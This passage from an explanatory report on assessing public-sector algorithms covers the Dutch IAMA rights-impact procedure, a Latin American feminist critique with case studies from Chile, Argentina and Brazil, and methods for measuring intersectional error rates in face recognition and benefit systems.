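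A project leader, a data scientist and a lawyer form the core of the team. Gerards and colleagues recommend that four to seven people meet in person under a discussion leader for two two-hour sessions and a final one-hour session, with time between sessions for legal research.

Part 1 covers the reason for the system. The town would state the problem, its goals, the public values at stake, the legal basis and the person ultimately responsible. It would also need an exit strategy in case it later wanted to stop using the model. Part 2 covers the algorithm and its data, including what performance is good enough and what happens when the model is wrong. Gerards and colleagues concede that this part is hard to complete for a generative AI system, because the deployer usually cannot find out what data an outside supplier used.

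In Part 3, the team describes how staff will use the output. The team records whether caseworkers can depart from the ranking, whether the model applies to a particular area or group, which people it may harm, and whether those people have a say. The team might find that caseworkers are formally allowed to overrule the ranking but have only ten minutes for each file.

### Weighing an infringement against its purpose

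In Part 4, an infringement means any restriction of a right, and it can be lawful if sufficiently justified. The team lists every right the model might affect, then narrows the list to those it could realistically affect. For the town, these are the rights to social assistance, private life and equal treatment.

The lawyer next checks whether a specific statute or court ruling already settles the matter. Suppose a trial on past files gave these results.

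| | Single parents | Other households |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly paid | 1,440 | 8,160 |
| Of these, flagged | 180 | 260 |
| Overpaid | 60 | 340 |
| Of these, flagged | 15 | 45 |

The base rate of overpayment is 4% for both single parents and everyone else, but the false positive rate is 12.5% for single parents and about 3% for everyone else. If most of the single parents are women, the model may discriminate indirectly by sex, and the town must meet the conditions for justification in Dutch equal treatment law. The general balancing that follows does not replace that test, because it applies only where specific law gives no complete or satisfactory answer.

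The team begins the balancing by rating the infringement as serious, medium or light. The rating depends on how important the affected aspect of the right is, judged by its closeness to values such as dignity and autonomy, and on how far the system would restrict it. Suspending the income of a household that lives on social assistance would be rated serious because it is a far-reaching restriction of something close to human dignity.

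The rating determines how strong the case for the system has to be. A serious infringement is proportionate only if the system is likely to be very effective and no alternative would work. For a minor infringement, a small improvement and a brief look at alternatives can be enough. The team applies this standard first to effectiveness and then to necessity. If the system fails either test, the team is told to stop and rethink the system.

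The town's model would find 60 overpaid households among the 500 it flagged, while a random selection of 500 would find about 20. That is a real improvement, but 440 correctly paid households would temporarily lose their income. Suppose also that the town once wrote to every household asking it to confirm its income, and 40 reported a change. It would then be very hard to call the model necessary, because the letters found two thirds as many cases without suspending anyone's payments.

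So the team redesigns it to ignore household composition, and payments now continue during an investigation. The new version finds 50 overpaid households, ten fewer than before, and wrongly flags 450 others, of which 72 are single parents (5%) and 378 are other households (4.6%). The harm is much smaller, though caseworkers still read bank statements. This affects an important right in a more limited way, and Gerards and colleagues suggest that such cases will often count as medium.

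In Part 5, the team weighs all the considerations together, including interests that are not rights, such as cost and efficiency. It then advises a senior official or politician, who decides and accepts any remaining risk. The procedure narrows the choice and records the reasons, but it does not produce a single correct answer. One team might recommend the redesigned model, while another might recommend sending the letters every year and testing whether the model finds anyone the letters miss.

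### Vague and costly, or honest about the choice?

That last step is open to criticism because two competent teams may rate the same infringement differently, and Gerards and colleagues themselves write that such a weighing can never be entirely rational. Three sessions with four to seven people also take 20 to 35 hours of staff time, not counting the lawyer's research. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a Catalan form that combines the data protection and rights assessments, is 64 pages long.

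The best evidence on how officials handle these assessments comes from Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026), who evaluated ten completed IAMAs for the Dutch interior ministry, all using the first version. Four were of high quality, with nearly every question answered fully and with reasons. The other six contained many incomplete or irrelevant answers. In the human rights part, 35% of answers were incomplete. Three assessments never made clear what problem the algorithm was meant to solve, which makes it hard to judge whether the algorithm is necessary.

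Officials sometimes answered a question by describing a procedure. When asked about data quality, for example, they named the person who checks the data but didn't say what that person found. They also tended to describe effects from the organisation's point of view rather than the citizen's. In the town's case, that would mean carefully counting the money recovered but hardly counting the suspended families.

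The sample was small and probably makes the procedure look better than it is. The ministry invited dozens of organisations, and only five responded, perhaps those most confident in their work. The evaluators could judge whether an answer fitted the question, but not whether it was true. However, all the organisations said the IAMA had started an ethical discussion that had been rare or absent before. *Algoritmes in Actie* (2026), by Data School, the Utrecht group behind the IAMA, defends it on similar grounds, as a way to prompt deliberation rather than supply ready-made answers. Such discussions benefit the agency, but if nobody records them, they do little for a household whose payments have stopped.

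The second version addresses some of this. Its human rights part has grown from 7 questions to 16, so officials now answer in smaller steps what they previously had to answer all at once. No comparable evaluation of the second version exists yet.

Defenders of rights assessments reply that a score involves the same judgments but hides them. Mantelero's method rates each right separately as low, medium, high or very high, based on how likely and severe the harm is, how many people are exposed to it and how hard it is to undo. Rijo reports that the method doesn't convert the ratings to numbers or average them across rights. The Catalan data protection authority has taken a similar approach in a free tool for deployers. The tool rates four risk indicators for each affected right, according to Rijo (2026) in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*.

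The town's original design shows how an average can hide a severe risk. If the team rated the risk to social assistance as very high (4), to equal treatment as high (3), to private life as medium (2) and to data protection as low (1), the average would be 2.5. A different model with two high and two medium ratings would also average 2.5, although only the first could leave a family without money for food. Canada's total has the same weakness, since a low score for data can offset a severe effect on people.

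This reply only partly answers the charge of vagueness. Rating a risk "very high" is as subjective as scoring it 4, and rights that are rated separately must still be compared eventually. A score also has consequences that a narrative lacks. In Canada, a human must make the final decision at Level III, whereas under Article 27 the town could rate every risk "very high", notify the authority and start using the system. A government could combine the two approaches by keeping the ratings separate but requiring outside review whenever any risk is rated "very high".

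## What does the Latin American feminist framework ask?

*Not My AI* sets out a Latin American framework that Joana Varon, founder of the Brazilian organisation Coding Rights, and Paz Peña, a consultant on technology and human rights, developed for feminist groups that wanted to challenge government software. The framework begins with who asked for a system and who stands to gain or lose from it. A Dutch assessment begins later, after an agency has proposed a system and described the problem it is meant to solve, though the assessment team can still advise against it.

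Varon and Peña began with a survey of government projects. Using desk research and a questionnaire sent to digital rights groups, they had found 24 by April 2021, in Chile, Brazil, Argentina, Colombia, Mexico and Uruguay. The projects concerned education, the courts, policing, public health and social benefits, and several were pilots or at an early stage.

The two researchers looked for projects that were likely to harm gender equality, so their 24 projects cannot be used to estimate how common such harm is among government systems in general. The researchers also do not claim to have found every harmful project. Governments often made great promises when they announced a system and then published little more about it. The researchers wanted to show where governments in the region were already using AI and to start a public debate about it.

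### The seven categories

Varon and Peña used two of these cases and earlier criticism, much of it about the United States, to identify seven signs of what they call oppressive AI.

The first is surveillance of the poor. Governments hold far more data on people who claim benefits than on people who pay for private services, so a model built on those data subjects the first group to close scrutiny and the second to very little. This scrutiny falls particularly on women, because they have less access to education and paid work and so find it harder to leave poverty.

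Embedded racism means a system reproduces racial exclusion while looking more objective than the officials it replaces. Patriarchal design means a system sorts everyone into two genders or relies on old stereotypes about women and sexuality. Brazilian agencies, for example, used facial recognition to control access to public services but published no error rates by group, so nobody could tell how often the software shut out transgender people.

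Colonial extractivism is the broadest category. It includes cases where companies, often foreign ones, treat poor people's data as a free raw material. It also includes the mining of lithium and other minerals for electronic devices, sometimes on land that Indigenous communities are defending.

For Varon and Peña, the automation of neoliberal policy means software that helps a state cut welfare budgets, attach intrusive conditions to benefits, or pick out individuals for help instead of guaranteeing a service to everyone. Precarious labour is the badly paid work of labelling images and cleaning databases. The last category, lack of transparency, covers the people, places and decisions behind a system as well as its code. The public should be able to see all of these, and independent bodies should do some of the checking because most individuals have no time for it.

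Varon and Peña ask broad questions, such as whether a system is "automating neoliberal policies". The versions below are narrower, so that an assessor could answer them from contracts, budgets and test results.

| Category | Question for an assessor |
|---|---|
| Surveillance of the poor | Which income groups do the data cover, and which do they leave out? |
| Embedded racism | Do errors differ by race, ethnicity or migrant status, and who checked? |
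| Patriarchal design | Does the system record more about women than men, or recognise only two genders? |
| Colonial extractivism | What does the supplier get, including data, and where do its materials come from? |
| Automated neoliberal policy | Will fewer people receive a service as of right once the system is running? |
| Precarious labour | Who labelled and cleaned the data, and on what pay and terms? |
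| Lack of transparency | Can outsiders read the contract, the error rates and any audit? |

### Whether to build the system at all

Before any of these questions, Varon and Peña ask why the system should be built, whether it is really needed, and who requested it. They consider these questions the most neglected and want governments to ask them before development starts, when it is easiest to refuse.

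A government can decide not to use a predictive model. Between 2011 and 2015, researchers led by Rhema Vaithianathan developed two models to predict child maltreatment in New Zealand. The plan was to compare the predictions with what later happened, without showing them to frontline staff. Anne Tolley, the minister for social development, apparently worried that children identified as at risk in such a study would get no help. She wrote "Children are not lab rats" on the briefing paper, and the country used neither model.

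Vaithianathan's centre at Auckland University of Technology later built the Allegheny tool. In 2018, the centre won a contract in Chile together with GobLab, a laboratory at Adolfo Ibáñez University.

### Chile's Alerta Niñez

The contract was for Sistema Alerta Niñez, or the Child Alert System, which gives children a risk score so that Local Childhood Offices can offer families early help. In *The Child Alert System*, Valderrama (2021) pieced together the system's history from tender documents, official reports and information requests.

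Chile chose the alert system before it had opened the offices that would use its scores. Sebastián Piñera promised the system in his programme for government, and the ministry of social development put it out to tender in 2018. The two universities were the only bidders, at 159 million pesos (about 231,000 US dollars). The tender had no separate criterion for ethics. The offices opened the following year as pilots in 12 municipalities.

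The prototype drew on records of about 3.9 million children, with up to 280 variables for each. These included school results, risks during the mother's pregnancy, earlier contact with child protection services, and crimes within 300 and 1,000 metres of the home. No database records every violation of a child's rights, so the developers used contact with SENAME, the national children's service, within two years as a proxy. The model was best at predicting one kind of contact, separation from the family. That category included teenagers in juvenile detention, so the developers trained a tool for protecting children partly on detention records.

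In the best result, 77.5% of the 14- and 15-year-olds who were later separated had scores in the top 5%. A model can achieve this and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 500 out of 100,000 teenagers will be separated, and the system flags the 5,000 with the highest scores. It finds about 388 of the 500, but the other 4,612 on its list, or 92%, will not be separated. Valderrama points out that the developers reported no false positive rates.

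The developers did examine class. Their data over-represented families who use public services, and the model was better at finding children at risk in poor homes than in rich ones. They considered this tolerable because a high score led only to an offer of help. If a family refused, the case manager would move on to the next one on the list. They contrasted this with a tool that advises on parole, where a mistake can keep someone in prison. They also argued that preventive services have limited places, which should go to the families at greatest risk. To address the class bias, they suggested training staff to look more carefully for risks in wealthier homes.

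This is a reasonable defence of the offer, but a family that never asked for help may still find the visit intrusive or shaming. The crime and poverty variables could also lead to more case managers working in poor districts, where they would notice and record more problems. At the time of Valderrama's study, local staff's alerts did not feed into the model, so this feedback loop was a risk rather than an observed effect.

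The developers said less about race, writing that "frankly, we do not see similar concerns regarding race" in Chile, although children's rights groups had warned that the system would stigmatise Indigenous people, migrants and the poor. The model had more variables about mothers than about fathers because the public records it used include data on women throughout pregnancy.

The score largely determined whom local staff approached, although they could depart from its ranking and officials described it as a supplement to what staff already knew. In November 2020, the offices had found 56.8% of the children they were helping through the score, 32% through alerts in an early childhood programme, and only 11.2% through local professionals.

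The transparency question has the clearest answer. A few months into the pilot, the ministry decided it needed an audit for possible bias, which the Inter-American Development Bank paid for and the Spanish consultancy Eticas carried out. When Varon and Peña used Chile's transparency law to ask about the system, the government refused to disclose the audit's results. It had also refused to give Valderrama a breakdown of the flagged children under its care by sex, age, class, migrant status and disability, saying the figures might identify individuals. That risk could justify withholding figures for very small groups, but hardly a count of boys and girls in a programme that served more than 3,000 children. The audit may have led to improvements, but nobody outside the government can check whether it did.

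Varon and Peña see a 40-year-old policy of rationing help to the poor, now made to look technical. Valderrama, by contrast, thinks combining the scores with local knowledge "could be worth it" if the ministry first publishes what the model predicts and how, and lets people contest the results.

Chile has since made this kind of targeting permanent. Law 21.430 requires Local Childhood Offices nationwide to use a "targeting instrument" to detect risks to children. The Ministerio de Desarrollo Social y Familia's *Regula aspectos técnicos y de funcionamiento del Sistema de Información de Protección* (2026) lists this instrument as one of five parts of a national information system on children. The list does not specify whether the instrument's model is the 2019 prototype, a revision or a replacement.

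Chile's Transparency Council now wants agencies to state what data a tool uses, whether outsiders helped to design it, what it cost and whether it has been audited, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *CPLT detecta brechas de información en sistemas automatizados y semiautomatizados del Estado* (2026). That would reveal the existence of an audit like Eticas's, but not necessarily its findings. GobLab now offers agencies an algorithmic impact assessment and a tool for measuring bias. Hermosilla (2026), who directed GobLab when it worked on Alerta Niñez, reports that agencies' websites had no information about 80% of the government systems in one review.

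### Salta's pregnancy predictions

In 2017, mothers under 19 accounted for 4,914 births in Salta, a province in north-western Argentina, or more than 18% of the total. That year the governor, Juan Manuel Urtubey, announced an agreement with Microsoft to use AI to address the province's most urgent problems, including teenage pregnancy and school dropout. According to *Inteligencia artificial y sesgos* (Pedace, Schleider and Balmaceda, 2023), the data came from surveys that the province and civil society groups carried out in 2016 and 2017. They surveyed just under 300,000 people, all in low-income neighbourhoods of the provincial capital, including 12,692 girls aged 10 to 19. The survey recorded details such as ethnicity, country of origin, disability, the number of people in the home and whether the bathroom had hot water.

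In April 2018, Urtubey said on television that the technology could identify, by name and address, which girl was "86% predestined" to have a teenage pregnancy five or six years later. An official at the province's Ministry of Early Childhood claimed it was almost 90% accurate. Journalists linked these claims to a method that a Microsoft employee had published online, with thanks to the ministry. *About the automatic prediction of teenage pregnancies* (2019), by LIAA, the applied AI laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires, describes three faults in that method.

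The first problem is how the model was tested. Engineers normally test a model on data that it didn't see in training. Most girls in the survey had not been pregnant, so the engineer balanced the data with SMOTE, a technique that adds synthetic records that differ only slightly from real ones. But the engineer did this before randomly splitting the data, so near-copies of the same girl's record ended up in both the training and test sets.

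Suppose SMOTE turned the record of each girl who had been pregnant into four near-copies, and 70% of all records went into training. If one of the four was in the test data, the chance that at least one of the other three was in the training data would be 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. The model could then score well on the test by memorising training records. LIAA notes that even a model given only the girls' names would appear to predict pregnancy under these conditions. The laboratory concluded that nobody could know the system's true accuracy.

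Dividing the data first would have fixed that fault, but not the other two. Families often hide teenage pregnancies or end them in secret, and Argentina still banned most abortions at the time, so the survey probably recorded more pregnancies in some parts of society than in others. The data also described each girl's life at the time of the survey, when she was already pregnant or had been, whereas a forecast needs data from five or six years earlier. At best, the system could recognise girls who were or had been pregnant. LIAA did not examine the predictions about school dropout, so we don't know how well they worked.

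Varon and Peña object to the idea as well as the execution. The pregnancy data covered only girls and left out the boys and men involved. Some of the girls were 10 years old, an age at which pregnancy results from sexual violence, so for them the system was in effect scoring how likely they were to be victims of a crime. Urtubey made the claim during the national debate on legalising abortion, and Varon and Peña argue that the promise of prediction helped opponents present legal abortion as unnecessary. The president of the CONIN foundation, the ministry's partner in the project, campaigned against both legal abortion and condoms.

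Microsoft's defence was that people had given the information voluntarily and that early warnings let the government work on prevention. The province said it had handled the data legally. The software took no action beyond passing a list to the ministry. Pedace and colleagues found no protocol for how the ministry would use the list and no measurement of its effects. The official in charge spoke of strengthening families. When an interviewer asked whether the programme included sex education and contraceptives, he replied only that his team gave the results to the relevant departments, and without an answer to that question even an accurate prediction would have been of little use.

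The grand claims stopped after the provincial government changed in 2019, though Pedace and colleagues do not report a formal closure. Three other Argentine provinces and La Guajira in Colombia had adopted versions by then or soon afterwards. *El pediatra me dijo que estaba embarazada* (2026), a study by the United Nations population agency's Argentine office (UNFPA Argentina), takes a different approach. It examines how girls in Salta came to have an unintended pregnancy and what it meant to them, on the view that statistics cannot capture this.

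### Projeto Horus in Brazil

In September 2019 Brazil's Ministry of Citizenship signed a six-month agreement with Microsoft to test a similar system, which the press called Projeto Horus. It was meant to support Criança Feliz (Happy Child), an early childhood programme, and started in Campina Grande, a city in the poor north-east. The agreement cited Microsoft's experience in Salta. Critics in Argentina had published their objections the year before.

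Varon and Peña obtained the agreement through information requests. Each side paid its own costs, and Microsoft accepted no liability for losses or for whether the system would work. The ministry named three social assistance databases as sources and said it had no information about the system's margin of error. In December 2020 it added that it could not provide figures on effectiveness because the agreement had expired and Criança Feliz was not using the technology. But the work plan had required both parties to evaluate the results. Microsoft cancelled an interview after the researchers sent their questions, including one about the trial's results.

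The Brazilian trial ended without a public record of how much staff time it took, which data Microsoft saw or whether the idea worked, so the next ministry to receive such an offer can't learn from it.

### Neutral checklists and political judgements

The Salta case illustrates why Varon and Peña distrust neutral checklists. If the engineer had divided the data correctly and published error rates for every group, the ministry would still have had a list of girls' names and no stated plan for helping them. Varon and Peña cite a review of AI principles that found eight common themes, including privacy, fairness and human control. None of these themes is about who has power over whom. They think people using such a checklist look for ways to repair a system and take for granted that the agency should have it. In *Not My A.I*, Varon and Peña (2022) extend this criticism to human rights frameworks,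 which they think set important goals but overlook how unequally people can use their rights.

This criticism is fair for many sets of principles but less so for the Dutch IAMA, which requires a team to consider alternatives and includes instructions to stop if the system is unnecessary. The feminist framework also includes questions about what the supplier gains and whose political project the system serves. In Salta, answering those questions would have meant examining the ministry's partners.

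The framework is much less useful for reaching a verdict. It doesn't specify how large a gap in error rates, or how many ticked categories, should stop a project. Varon and Peña conclude that Alerta Niñez ticks "most of the boxes" and that the Salta system and Projeto Horus tick all of them. But they present no evidence about who labelled or cleaned the data for any of the three, so the tick for precarious labour is based on how the industry generally works. A tick can mean that someone has shown a harm or only that the harm is plausible.

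Varon and Peña also suggest that a system is probably oppressive if it neither exposes the powerful nor involves its users in the design. Taken literally, this would make most government software probably oppressive, including a program that schedules ambulance repairs. They call the framework a work in progress and a general guide for questions, and it works better as a guide than as a pass-or-fail test. Guerra's *Towards a feminist framework for AI development* is more procedural, with practical steps such as agreeing on roles and identifying risks and conflicts within the group. But it is meant for organisations and communities developing their own AI, not for officials buying it.

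Some categories also build in a political conclusion. Two assessors could agree that Alerta Niñez ranks families for a limited service and still disagree about whether that is wrong. A critic of neoliberal policy would say that the ranking makes families wait for a service that should be theirs by right. A supporter of targeting would reply that families have to wait anyway, because there are too few case managers, and that the score at least puts the children in most danger near the front of the queue. The framework includes a question about who loses if the government builds a system, but none about who loses if it doesn't build one.

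Official forms also have political premises. Canada's, for example, includes a ready-made list of the drawbacks of not automating. Whether using the feminist framework or an official form, an assessor can limit the influence of these premises by recording facts separately from judgements. People of any politics can check how many families receive help, who chose the supplier and what the contract allows. Whether to ration help by score is a judgement for elected politicians to defend.

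The dispute over Alerta Niñez is also partly factual. The developers' case would be much stronger if families visited after the model identified them did better than similar families who were not visited. In 2020 the ministry could not even say what share of the children's risk scores had risen or fallen over the previous six months.

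## How is harm at the intersection of groups measured?

Suppose an agency tests a fraud-detection system on the records of 400 people who have done nothing wrong, 100 from each of four groups. The system flags 80 of them.

| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| White | 10 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Both | 40 of 200 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |

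A system can have the same false positive rate for women and men, and for Black and white people, yet flag Black women and white men three times as often as Black men and white women. An agency that compared only by gender and then by race could truthfully report no difference on either. This is a statistical version of the gap that Crenshaw found in employment law.

Gaps between groups rarely cancel out completely in real results. More often, a gap is visible for one characteristic, but most of it comes from a single combination of characteristics.

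### What tests of face recognition found

The best-known early measurement of this kind is Gender Shades, a 2018 study by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, and found it made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. That software is now old, and guessing someone's gender is a different task from recognising who they are.

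*Reconhecimento facial no setor público e identidades trans* (Silva and Varon, 2021), a study of face recognition in Brazilian public services, summarises a 2019 evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tested 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers. Most of the algorithms performed differently for different demographic groups. In searches for one face among many, Black women had the most false matches.

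The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives a full breakdown for the software that British police use to search custody photographs. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images. In 3,914 searches, it left the volunteer's own picture out of the database, so any match was false. These are the shares of those searches that produced a false match when the police's minimum similarity score, or threshold, was 0.8.

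| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Black | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| White | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The rate for Black people as a whole was 5.5%, which was not close to the rate for either Black women or Black men. The rates by gender, 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men, are also misleading, because nearly all of the gap came from Black women. Without them, and with the other groups weighted by their number of volunteers, the rate would be about 1.2% for women and 1.4% for men. An official who saw only the rates by gender might therefore look for a fault that affected women in general.

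The rates also depend heavily on the threshold. At 0.7, the software returned a false match in 72% of searches with a Black woman's photograph and 8% of those with a white man's. At 0.9, it returned no false matches but missed more people who were in the database, finding 99% of the Asian men and only 83% of the Black men. An assessor therefore needs the results for the threshold that the police use.

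A group with a high rate of harm may still be a minority of the people harmed. The risk falls on the person whose custody photograph comes up by mistake, usually someone of the same ethnicity and gender as the person the police are looking for. The laboratory estimated who would wrongly come up first if searches followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales, with the threshold at 0.7. Black women, who account for about 1% of those arrests, would make up 9% of the wrong top matches. But 72% would be men, because the police mostly search for men.

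Some newer results are better. A Home Office *Summary* (2025) of tests on the intended replacement reports that it has accurate settings with no significant demographic variation. *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology*, a police account of an earlier test, reports the same for the system used by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. However, Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that this system produced significantly more false matches for Black people at lower thresholds. "No significant variation" can also mean that a test was too small to detect a difference. In the test of the current software, Black women had a false match rate of 1.2% at a threshold of 0.85 and Black men had no false matches, but the laboratory judged the variation at that setting too small to be statistically significant.

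### Too many groups and too few people

Testing every combination of groups soon becomes unmanageable because there are so many. Two genders, five ethnic groups, four age bands, three income levels, two disability statuses and ten districts produce 2,400 combinations. A town with data on 10,000 people would have an average of about four people per combination, and many combinations would have none.

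For a rate *p* among *n* people, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If the system flags 12 out of 40 people, the rate is 30% and the margin is about 14 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 16% to 44%. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 320 people. In the opening example, 100 people per cell are enough to show that the 20-point gap between Black and white women is unlikely to be chance. With ten people per cell, the same rates would mean three flagged women in one group and one in the other, a difference that could easily be chance.

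Testing many combinations also produces false alarms. At the conventional 5% significance level, an assessor who tests 2,400 combinations should expect about 120 false alarms even if the system treats everyone alike. A stricter level reduces the false alarms but makes real differences easier to miss. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) describes how analysts who ignore uncertainty can mistake random variation for bias in a small group and overlook a small but real disparity in a large one.

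*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) uses the term "resolution limit" for the point at which uncertainty exceeds the disparity being measured. Beyond that point, developers who train a model to remove every visible gap may only be fitting it to noise.

The National Physical Laboratory dealt with part of this problem through targeted recruitment. Its 401 volunteers included 60 Black women, whereas a random sample of that size from England and Wales would include about eight. Even so, the 95% range for Black women's false match rate runs from about 5% to 15%. Each volunteer supplied about ten photographs, but photographs of the same woman are not independent tests. Targeted recruitment also works only for a few combinations of groups, which someone has to choose in advance.

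### Measures for small groups

Subgroup fairness lets an assessor examine many combinations of groups without weighting them equally. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) discusses a version called statistical parity subgroup fairness. For each group, the assessor multiplies the difference between its rate and the overall rate by the group's share of the population, then checks that the result is below a chosen limit. Software can search for the combination with the worst result.

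In the opening example, Black women are 25% of the people tested and their rate is 10 points above average, so the result is 2.5 points. If the limit is 1 point, the system fails. The weighting keeps tiny, noisy groups from dominating the result, but it also gives the smallest groups the least protection. If the system flagged every member of a group that makes up 1% of the population, the result would be only 0.8 points and the system would pass.

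Multicalibration means that risk scores are accurate, to within a small error, for many overlapping groups as well as overall. Suppose a model gives each of 100 Black women and 100 white women a 20% risk of having been overpaid, and 10 of the Black women and 30 of the white women turn out to have been overpaid. The scores are accurate for the 200 women together, but they overstate the risk for Black women by 10 points and understate it for white women by the same amount. To achieve multicalibration, developers search a long list of overlapping groups for errors like this, correct the scores, and repeat until the remaining errors are small.

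Multicalibration assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct. If caseworkers investigated Black women more often and so found more of their overpayments, a multicalibrated model would reproduce that pattern. Scores can also be accurate while false positive rates differ between groups, which matters especially in policing and the courts.

When a group is small, pooled estimates also use data from the whole population. A simple version adds the same number of imaginary people to every group, flagged at the average rate. If that rate is 20% and the analyst adds 40 people to each group, eight of them flagged, the results are as follows.

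| People in the group | Flagged | Observed rate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 30% | 22% |
| 40 | 12 | 30% | 25% |
| 400 | 120 | 30% | 29% |

Pooling prevents an agency from overreacting to three flagged people. However, it assumes that a small group resembles everyone else until the data show otherwise, and that assumption is wrong when a harm is intersectional. With ten people in each cell of the opening example, the pooled estimates would be 22% for Black women and 18% for white women, so a threefold difference would almost disappear. An agency that uses pooling should also publish the raw counts.

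Interviews, complaints and case files can reveal causes of harm that error rates don't show, although they can't be used to calculate a rate. Silva and Varon interviewed five transgender activists. One of them, Bruna Benevides, is a Black woman who works for Brazil's national association of transgender people. She described seeing an airport worker signal to a colleague to set off the scanner's alarm before she reached it. If her account is right, a technical test of the scanner would have found nothing wrong. Such accounts can also help an assessor choose which combinations of groups to test with a larger sample.

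### Ratio gaps and absolute gaps

Even with good data, the choice of measure can change which policy looks fairer. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, compared two ways of rationing a public service. Under strict ranking, the agency serves everyone in the first category before moving to the next. Under weighting, each category gets a fixed share. They assumed that everyone within a category had the same chance of being served, so that any gap between groups would come from the rule itself.

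One study applied two rules to shelter counts from a large North American city in October 2024. The ranking rule gave families priority over single adults for permanent housing and did not mention refugees. But when there was enough housing for only 5% of the shelter population, 5.5% of refugee claimants got a home, compared with 4.4% of other people, because every home went to a family and a larger share of refugee claimants were in families.

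The refugees' chances of getting a home were only 1.1 percentage points higher, but that was a relative difference of 26%. Giving 70% of the housing to families and 30% to single adults reduced the relative advantage to 13%. Moon and Guha chose those weights arbitrarily, and they simulated the allocation rather than recording who got a home. The groups combined family type with refugee status, so the results don't directly measure differences by race and gender.

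The ratio is especially unstable when one group gets almost nothing. In another of Moon and Guha's examples, 40% of one group and 1% of another receive a service, a gap of 39 points and a ratio of 40. If a slightly larger budget adds one percentage point to each, the gap stays at 39 points but the ratio falls to about 20.

Two invented housing policies show how the measures can disagree.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
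|---|---|---|
| Housed in the first group | 40 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 |
| Housed in the second group | 20 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |
| Absolute gap | 2 points | 10 points |
| Ratio of the chances of getting a home | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Ratio of the chances of missing out | 1.02 | 1.14 |

Policy A has the smaller absolute gap, while policy B has the smaller ratio. A looks better again if the assessor compares the chances of missing out, yet B houses more people from both groups. For two fixed groups, the absolute gap and the ratio of people housed always rank the policies the same way if both policies favour the same group and provide the same number of homes. The two measures can rank them differently when one policy provides more homes, so an assessment should report the number of people helped beside either measure.

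Moon and Guha argue that officials may accept a system because its absolute gaps are small, while people waiting for a home are more likely to feel the ratio. This is plausible, but a simulation can't show how people feel. They don't reject ranking altogether. A lottery would give everyone the same chance, but it would ignore that some people need help much more urgently.

### When nobody records the group

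All of these measures require data on who belongs to which group. In *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics*, Tomasev, McKee and colleagues (2021) give several reasons why sexual orientation and gender identity are often missing from data. Form designers may not have thought to ask about them. In some countries the answer could expose someone to violence or prosecution, and in others privacy law restricts collecting this information. Identity can also change over time and between settings, so a fixed category may not fit.

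A system with a low overall error rate can still have a high error rate for a group that its records don't identify. If an identity check wrongly rejects 50 out of 1,000 people, the overall error rate is 5%. An unidentified group of 100 people could include none of those 50 or all of them, so its error rate could be anywhere from zero to 50%.

Silva and Varon found this problem in Brazil's social security institute, the INSS, which wanted pensioners to take a selfie to prove they were still alive. An app compared the selfie with the photograph on the person's driving licence or voter registration. The harmful error is a false rejection, where the software fails to match someone to their own photograph. A transgender person whose official photograph predates their transition could be at particular risk.

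In a 2019 trial, the system validated 64.32% of attempts. In the larger pilot that followed, 70.89% of the people who opened the service completed the check, 4.53% failed it and 24.57% never took the face test. Among those who took the test, about 6% failed. The INSS gave no breakdown of these figures by group. It told Silva and Varon that it had identified no incidents of the kind they asked about, but did not say whether it had looked for any.

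Serpro, the state company that supplied the technology, said it could not compile statistics on false positives because this would mean monitoring its clients' data. Silva and Varon reply that Serpro could have published error rates from pilot tests. A test with consenting volunteers would not need clients' data.

In Brazil's Federal District, a system that checked faces on buses blocked the travel pass of Maria Eduarda, a Black transgender student, and an appeal did not restore it. Her case shows that both the software and the appeal could fail, but not how often. In São Paulo, the bus authority blocked 331,641 passes in the two years after it introduced face recognition, with no public account of how many blocks were justified. Silva and Varon surveyed transgender people, and 90.5% of respondents thought the technology could operate in a transphobic way. They note in their English summary,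 *Threats in the usage of facial recognition technologies for authenticating transgender identities*, that the survey is not statistically representative.

Tomasev and colleagues warn that inferring missing identity data from other records could reveal someone's identity without their consent. They discuss methods that avoid such inference, such as training a model to limit the worst error rate that any sufficiently large group could face, whoever its members are. These methods may improve a system, but an agency can't use them to find out whether the system excludes transgender people in particular.

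Asking volunteers to describe themselves is safer, although those who agree may differ from those who don't. The categories also need some detail, because a single category for gay men and lesbian women, for example, can hide differences between them. Tomasev and colleagues cite research finding that US laws against job discrimination, on average, raised gay men's hourly wages by 2.7% and reduced lesbian women's employment by 1.7%.

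Some remedies don't depend on measurement. An agency can offer a way to prove identity without face recognition, and keep paying a pension while it investigates a failed check. These steps help anyone the software rejects, whatever the reason.

### A harm map

A harm map brings measurements and other evidence together in one table. An assessor can use the five types of harm in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023), which are based on a review of 172 articles and frameworks. Allocative harm means losing a resource or opportunity. Representational harm means a system demeans a group or leaves it out. Quality-of-service harm means the system works worse for some people, and interpersonal harm includes violations of privacy and safety. Social system harm affects communities and institutions, for example by deepening inequality.

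| Group | Stage of the system | Type of harm | Evidence | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women in UK custody photographs | Matching, at the chosen threshold | Quality of service | Measured: 9.9% false matches at 0.8 | Higher threshold or better algorithm |
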